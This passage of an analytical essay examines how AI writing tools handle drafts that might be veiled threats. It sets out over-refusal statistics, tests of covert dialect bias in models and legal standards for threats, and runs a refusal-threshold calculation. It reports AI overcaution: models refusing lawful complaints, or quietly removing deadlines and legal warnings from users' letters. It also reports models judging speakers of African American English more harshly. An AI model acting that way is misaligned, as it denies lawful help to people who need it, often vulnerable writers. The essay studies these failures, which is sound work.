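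In a later study by Dunbar and Kubrin, *Imagining violent criminals* (2018), participants judged the writer of violent lyrics more harshly when the lyrics were labeled rap than when the label was country or heavy metal. The participants were judging brief texts on paper. A jury that hears testimony about the song and its author might or might not correct for the stereotype.

The finding that people took lyrics more literally when they were labeled "rap" matters most for threats, because whether a violent line is a threat often depends on whether the writer means it as a statement about the real world. A reader who assumes that rappers describe their own lives will treat a line as a confession or warning when he would accept the same line as storytelling in a country ballad. The police requests about drill music in London relied on a similar assumption. An AI company could easily repeat the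 experiment by giving its model the same lyrics under several genre labels and checking whether the answers change.

### Dialect and the models that judge it

Classifiers have had the same problem with dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues trained models on widely used collections of labeled tweets. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem was that the people who labeled the tweets had often misjudged those in the dialect. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect.

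That study is old, and it concerned small classifiers trained on those labels. Current chatbots learn from far more text and understand dialects much better, but understanding a dialect doesn't guarantee fair judgments of the people who speak it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed this in models that included GPT-4.

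Researchers gave the models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speaker. In one test, the models had to decide whether a defendant was guilty based only on a statement of his that was unrelated to the crime. They convicted about 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty for about 28% of the speakers of African American English and 23% of the others. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed no less bias, and training on human feedback taught models to avoid openly racist statements without removing the hidden bias.

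No court works like that, and the study did not cover threats, but it shows that a model can judge speakers more harshly for their dialect while saying nothing objectionable about race. A drafting tool could respond to a blunt complaint to a landlord with a warning in one dialect and a friendly edit in another. Overall refusal rates would not reveal this, so a developer would have to compare requests that make the same complaint in different dialects.

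### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers call a model's refusal of harmless requests "over-refusal". They measure it by collecting harmless requests that a model might refuse and counting the refusals. The best-known early test is *XSTest* by Paul Röttger and colleagues, first released in 2023. It contains 250 safe prompts, many of which use an alarming word innocently, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Another 200 prompts look similar but are unsafe, so a model cannot score well overall just by answering everything.

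At the time, Llama 2 with Meta's original standing instructions fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%, while GPT-4 fully refused about 6%. In 2024, *OR-Bench*, a much larger test by Justin Cui and colleagues, found that the models that refused the most harmful prompts also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, so their safety seemed to come partly from a general reluctance to answer.

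That tradeoff is now much smaller for clear cases. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused at most 0.34% of harmless requests in Anthropic's September 2026 tests, so it is unlikely to refuse a user who asks how to kill a Python process.

Angry letters are a harder test than the safe prompts in *XSTest*, which are safe once the reader understands them. A sentence such as "I'll be at your office on Monday and you won't like what I've got to say" can remain ambiguous after careful reading. Counting refusals also misses a common kind of over-blocking, in which the model writes a tenant's letter but removes the deadline and the mention of a lawsuit. The landlord can ignore the polite note that results, but it counts as a success because the model didn't refuse.

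### Ten thousand requests

Even a fairly accurate tool will wrongly flag many people if real threats are rare. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot to write a message, and 100 of them want a veiled threat. The other 9,900 are innocent. This proportion is invented because no company appears to have published a real one.

Suppose also that the chatbot classifies requests as accurately as GPT-oss:20b classified finished messages in ThreatCore. Bruni and colleagues found that the model correctly labeled 77.7% of veiled threats, so the chatbot would catch about 78 of the 100. The model also mislabeled 34.2% of harmless messages as threats, which would mean about 3,386 false alarms among the 9,900 innocent requests. Of the chatbot's 3,464 flags, 78 would be correct, or about 2%.

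Catching more threats would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the chatbot caught all 100 threats, that share would stay below 3% at the same false-alarm rate. Reducing false alarms raises it much more, as the next table shows by keeping the number of caught threats at 78 and changing only how often the chatbot flags an innocent request.

| Innocent requests flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of flags that are right |
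|---|---|---|
| 34.2% (GPT-oss:20b on ThreatCore) | 3,386 | 2% |
| 5% | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 99 | 44% |
| 0.34% (Fable 5.1 on clearly harmless requests) | 34 | 70% |

The first row is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic because ThreatCore's harmless messages are unusually hostile. Many are demands to jail politicians. People who ask a chatbot for help with messages mostly want something like a birthday greeting or a reply to their boss, which a model should rarely mistake for a threat. The last row is probably too optimistic for the opposite reason.

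Mistakes can also be concentrated in one group of users even when the average rate is low. If 300 of the 9,900 innocent requests were angry complaints, and the chatbot flagged those at the ThreatCore rate and no others, it would raise about 103 false alarms, or 1% of innocent requests. But it would flag about a third of the complaints, and the people making them may be the users who most need a well-written message.

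If the chatbot in the first row refuses every flagged request, it turns away 43 innocent people for each threat it catches. That policy is worthwhile only if stopping one veiled threat does more good than 43 wrongful refusals do harm. It may well be if the threat would leave a witness too scared to testify and the wrongful refusals only deprive people of a birthday joke. But many refused senders will write the threat themselves. If nine in ten do, the chatbot makes about 434 wrongful refusals for each threat it actually prevents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the figure is about 13.

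A chatbot can respond to a flag by asking who the message is for instead of refusing. Answering takes an innocent user a few seconds, so even a fairly low share of correct flags can be tolerable. If only 2% of flags were correct, the question would still be a nuisance, because a third of all innocent users would have to explain themselves.

### Whether a refusal silences anyone

Some people would say that this arithmetic exaggerates the harm of refusing lawful requests, because a private tool's refusal doesn't stop anyone from speaking. The user can write the message himself, ask a friend or try another chatbot, and faces none of the penalties that made courts worry about chilled speech.

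This argument is largely right for a single sentence, since anyone who can type a request for "You'll regret this" can type the sentence itself. It is weaker for a two-page letter about unpaid overtime, particularly if the writer has poor English, little schooling or a disability that makes writing hard. A refusal may also lead such a person to think the complaint was improper.

Many people now depend on these tools for writing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) estimates that about a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025. Writing was its most common use at work, and in about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked it to change text they had supplied. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates that by late 2024, AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer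 finance regulator. That figure is approximate because it is based on statistical patterns in word use. Such complaints are the kind of writing that an overcautious tool would wrongly refuse to help with.

Switching chatbots helps only if they make different mistakes. If three chatbots each wrongly refuse 5% of lawful complaints, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse one complaint in 8,000. If they wrongly refuse the same complaints, perhaps because they learned from similar data, all three will refuse one in 20. The true figure is presumably in between, and nobody seems to have measured it for complaints.

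People who want to do harm may be the most willing to try another AI system when one refuses. James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed former partners with threats and AI-generated sexual images, had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. A tenant who has never written a formal complaint is more likely to try one chatbot and give up. If so, a refusal may be more likely to stop that tenant than someone like Strahler.

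Owners of a private tool are still entitled to decide what it will write, just as a newspaper can reject a letter without censoring its author. But people seldom need a newspaper's help to write to their landlords. As more people rely on a few chatbots for that help, the companies that run them have a stronger reason to keep wrongful refusals rare. They can also limit a refusal to part of a request. If a chatbot leaves out one ominous line but writes the rest of a tenant's letter, including the deadline and the threat to sue, it blocks very little of what the tenant wanted to say.

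## The same drafting requests under each standard

A chatbot has to decide which lines in a letter are ominous before it can leave one out. The four tests sometimes give different answers, and six requests show where they differ.

A cleaner wants a letter that demands her unpaid wages and threatens to sue. A landlord wants a note telling a tenant that "accidents happen". The tenant has just reported him to a housing inspector, and the landlord gives no reason for the phrase. A man wants a message that shows his former partner he knows her daily routine, and he asks that nobody be able to prove anything from it. A novelist wants a speech in which a gangster frightens a shopkeeper. A protester wants help with a placard about a governor, with a slogan that some people read as a call to vote him out and others as a call to kill him. A woman pastes in a text she has received and asks whether it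 is a threat.

The last column of the table borrows Ofcom's approach to threats, although the Online Safety Act probably doesn't cover most private drafting.

| Request | Objective | Recklessness | Intent | Reasonable grounds to infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage demand | Write it | Write it | Write it | Write it |
| "Accidents happen" | Leave out the phrase | Warn him, and leave out the phrase if he insists without a good reason | Write it unless he reveals a wish to frighten | Leave out the phrase |
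| Former partner's routine | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gangster's speech | Write it | Write it | Write it | Write it |
| Protest slogan | Probably write it | Write it, and mention the violent reading | Write it | Probably write it |
| Recipient's question | Answer it | Answer it | Answer it | Answer it |

Four of the six requests get the same answer under every test. Threatening a lawsuit is a reasonable way to collect a debt, and a lawsuit is not violence. Readers of a novel don't think the gangster is talking to them. The woman with the text isn't sending anything, so no test gives a reason to refuse her request.

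The tests also agree about the former partner, but for different reasons. The message meets the objective test because she would be frightened to learn that he is watching her. He is at least reckless, because planning his denial in advance shows he has noticed how the message will look, and his wish for deniability is strong evidence of intent. If his request left out the part about proof, the intent column would change to "Write it".

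### The landlord and the protester

The landlord has a key to the tenant's home and controls the boiler and the wiring. A reasonable tenant who had just reported him could well read "accidents happen" as a veiled threat. Under the objective test, the tool writes the rest of the note and leaves out the phrase. Under the recklessness test, it first has to find out whether the landlord realizes the tenant could read the phrase that way. Under the intent test, it has no evidence yet that he means it as a threat.

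The landlord may have a good explanation, such as wanting to reassure a tenant who broke a window and apologized. That changes the answer even under the objective test, because the tenant knows about the window too. The tests differ only when the landlord has an innocent purpose that the tenant can't see. If he is worried about a loose stair rail that he has never mentioned, for example, the note will still frighten the tenant. A tool can usually solve this by mentioning the rail in the note, and a landlord who really is worried about it should welcome the change.

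The protester's slogan is harder to fix, because spelling out its meaning would ruin it. Most people would probably take it as politics on a placard at a rally, but a panel of readers might disagree. The protester probably knows the slogan can be read as violent, so awareness of the risk won't distinguish him from a reckless sender. He has to rely on the other parts of the recklessness test, which require the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable. The tool would then have to judge the worth of his political speech, which Justice Sotomayor did not want juries to do. Ofcom tells services to take particular care with political speech when they judge whether a post is likely to cause harassment or distress. The intent test is the easiest to apply here, because a man who says he wants a placard for a rally has given a plausible reason for his request.

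### How one more fact changes the answer

Suppose the man in the third request only wants to wish his former partner a happy birthday, but mentions that she has a protective order against him. Such orders often forbid all contact, so even a kind greeting could break the law. The order also makes it hard for him to claim he doesn't know she fears him, and a reasonable woman in her position would find almost any message from him alarming. Only the intent test would allow the greeting, so a tool that used that test would need a separate rule against helping people violate court orders. If the order lets him write about their children, the tool can still help with a plain note about pickup times.

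A stated purpose can change the answer in either direction. If the landlord adds that he wants the tenant too nervous to complain again, the tool should refuse under the intent test as well. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows Claude to stay wary for the rest of a conversation after a user mentions wanting to kill someone, even if he then claims to be joking. An innocent purpose is weaker evidence, because anyone can claim one. Anthropic holds that an unverified reason still makes a harmless reading more or less likely, and that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows, which is fair but doesn't protect the recipient.

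Naming a real target matters most for the novelist. If the shopkeeper in the speech shares a name and street address with the user's business partner, the partner would have reason to be afraid. The protester's slogan already names the governor, as political slogans often do, but adding the governor's home address would change the answer, much as addresses did on the abortion posters.

An earlier refusal doesn't change how the tenant would read the landlord's note, so the answer under the objective test stays the same. The refusal matters under the recklessness test because the landlord has now had a warning. Ofcom reasons similarly about one English public order offence. A poster has a defence if he had no reason to believe that anyone likely to be distressed would see the post, but he loses it if he learns otherwise from the service's decision to remove the post. Under the intent test,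 the tool has to look at whether the landlord responds to the refusal by explaining himself, for example, or just demands the phrase again.

Models respond differently to explanations and demands. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations in which a user with a harmless purpose asked for something that looked harmful, then followed up. Across 14 models, the first answers gave users between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information they legitimately needed. The total rose to between 37% and 75.2% when the user explained the purpose, and to between 15.3% and 49.6% when the user only objected, rephrased the request or stalled.

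The explanations had a downside, because the worst answer in those conversations was usually more harmful than the first. An initial flat refusal gave no lasting protection, since cautious and permissive models ended up at similar levels of harm. Every simulated user was honest, so the experiment can't show how often a liar would get the same help.

### How sure the tool has to be

A tool rarely knows whether a request is for a real threat, so it also needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that the request is for a real threat, *C* the cost of refusing a lawful request, and *H* the harm that refusing a real threat would prevent. If the tool refuses, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the refusal is a mistake only when the request is lawful. If it helps, its expected cost is *p* × *H*. Refusing is the better choice when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 −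 *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The tool should then refuse even though 19 out of 20 such requests may be innocent.

But *H* includes only the harm that a refusal prevents. If three-quarters of the people who want to send a threat would write it themselves if refused, refusing prevents a quarter of the harm, so *H* falls to five times *C* and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. If nine in ten would write it themselves, the threshold rises to 1/3.

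Nobody seems to have measured *C* or *H* for messages like these. The rule is still useful because it separates two choices that are easy to confuse: the legal standard, which determines what *p* is the probability of, and the threshold, which determines how high *p* has to be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a reasonable tenant would take the landlord's note as a threat, but only a 10% chance that he means it as one. With a threshold of 17%, the tool leaves out the phrase under the objective test but writes it under the intent test. At 5%, it leaves out the phrase under both. A company that adopts the intent standard but sets a low threshold may therefore refuse many of the same messages as one that adopts the objective standard.

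Companies can change a model's threshold fairly easily, but improving its estimate of *p* is harder. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models standing instructions with eight different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, while keeping the users' requests the same. They measured how willing each model was to refuse and how well its refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones.

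All 13 models were more likely to refuse when the instructions emphasized refusing than when they emphasized answering. The instructions had a smaller, less consistent effect on how well the models told the requests apart, which depended mostly on the model. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more without reliably making them more accurate.

These results come from general safety tests, not requests for veiled threats. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests under each set of instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question about an unsafe request as a failure to refuse, which may understate how well a model that asks one can recognize danger. But if the same pattern holds for threats, telling a chatbot to use the intent standard might mainly make it refuse less often, without making it better at spotting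 users who mean harm.

### A thousand landlords

Anthropic suggests that Claude think about *p* by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. Its example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most of the 1,000 are probably curious or want to avoid an accident. The information is easy to find, and telling people what not to mix gives a would-be poisoner little help. Claude should therefore answer, but hesitate if the message asks for detailed instructions for making the gas. Because so many people send similar messages, Anthropic thinks of each answer as a policy more than an individual choice.

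Suppose 1,000 landlords are each writing to a tenant who has just reported them, and all ask the tool to include "accidents happen" without explaining why. If 200 of them want to frighten the tenant, *p* is 20%. That is above the 17% threshold, so the tool should leave out the phrase for all 1,000, including the 800 who mean no harm.

A criminal court could not reason this way. Jurors may not convict a man because a fifth of the people in his position are guilty, and they have to decide what he had in mind. The exercise requires no finding about the individual user, so the tool may refuse an innocent user because of what other people would do with the same text, or help a malicious one because most people who send that request are harmless. This is easier to accept from a chatbot than from a court, since the innocent landlord loses only the wording he asked for. Anthropic adds that when a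 request is nearly always harmless, Claude can decline it without judging the user and can acknowledge that he is probably not malicious.

The decision to refuse depends on how much harm a request could do as well as on the share of requesters who mean ill. According to Anthropic, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one requester in a million would cause harm, while it should help with others even if most requesters mean ill, because those requesters could do little damage. A single menacing text falls between these extremes, and the same words are worse when sent to a witness or a woman in hiding.

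Each fact the user reveals shrinks the group of people who might make the same request, until it consists of people very much like this user. Considering the group then becomes more like judging one person. If 1,000 people ask for a message about a former partner's routine and also want nothing to be provable, hardly any of them can be innocent.

The weak point is that a model has to guess from its training who the 1,000 imaginary people are. If it associates a dialect with crime, it may imagine a more dangerous group whenever a user writes in that dialect. A company could check some of these guesses against its own records, for example by having people read a sample of real requests and estimate how many users wanted to frighten someone.

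### Between writing the note and refusing it

The landlord's chatbot has options besides writing the phrase or refusing the request. It can ask why he wants the phrase, tell him how the tenant might read it, or write a firm note without it.

Asking about the user's purpose is most useful under the recklessness and intent tests, which depend on what the user knows or wants. A dishonest landlord can falsely claim that a window is broken, but he might drop the phrase if he has to explain it.

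The threshold rule shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose a question burdens an innocent user a twentieth as much as a refusal does and prevents half as much harm. If *H* is five times *C*, the tool should write the message when *p* is below about 2%, ask when it is between 2% and 28%, and refuse when it is higher. The figures are invented, but a question that burdens users little and works fairly often will be the best response to a wide range of doubtful requests.

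The chatbot can sometimes avoid the extra round of conversation. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible meanings of an ambiguous request and answer each one in a single response. They tested this on question answering and on turning ordinary language into computer queries, not on messages between people. For the landlord, the chatbot could offer one note that reassures the tenant about a broken window and another that warns him about the stair rail. It would not have to offer a version meant to frighten him.

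When the chatbot explains to the landlord how the note might read, he can check that reason by imagining himself as the tenant. If he already seems hostile, the chatbot should keep the explanation short, because it would also confirm to him that the phrase works as a threat.

When the user has a legitimate demand, the most useful response is usually a firm version without the phrase. The landlord may be owed rent, and the chatbot can write a note stating the amount, the deadline and the legal step he will take next. The note is harmless whatever he had in mind, so the chatbot doesn't have to rely on his honesty. A firm version would be wrong for the man writing to his former partner, because he has no legitimate demand and she may not want to hear from him at all.

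*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that favors partial help of this kind. The method focuses on whether the answer is safe, instead of teaching the model to refuse whenever a request looks bad. One grader classifies the user's intent as benign, unclear or malicious, and the landlord's first request would probably be unclear. Another gives an outright refusal the lowest score for helpfulness. Judging the answer works well for an ominous phrase but less well for a birthday greeting that is frightening only because of who sends it, so the grader also has to consider the conversation.

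### How users react

Users prefer almost any other response to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated chatbot answers while imagining that they had either a harmless or a malicious purpose. The answers helped fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered a related topic, or gave general information without enough detail to act on. Participants liked full help best and the general answer second, whatever their assigned purpose. The general answer lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

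This only indirectly supports writing a firm note without the ominous phrase. The general answers in the experiment were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything had been left out. A vague wage demand is useless to the cleaner, and Anthropic tells Claude not to do a weaker version of a task without telling the user. The chatbot should instead write a specific letter and mention what it left out. Users might like that more than a vague answer because it is useful, or less because it tells them something was omitted. The participants were also role-playing, and someone who is actually angry with a tenant may react differently.

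Explaining a refusal seems to help only when refusals are rare. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of 599 people, found that explanations made participants more satisfied with an AI that refused occasionally, but not with one that refused often. The AI refused because it lacked an answer, not because a request looked dangerous. Participants also preferred made-up answers to refusals, even though they recognized that these answers were less accurate. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot should refuse, though it can help a company choose how to word the refusal. None of these studies measured the views of the people who would receive the messages.

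In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and analyzed the refusals. About 55% of the refusals offered help with something else, but only 39% provided it. About 70% gave ethical or legal reasons, usually by pointing out what was wrong with the request. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026.

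Li and colleagues did not test how users responded to this style. It seems appropriate for a man who wants to frighten his former partner without leaving proof, but it would insult a landlord who was thinking of a broken window.
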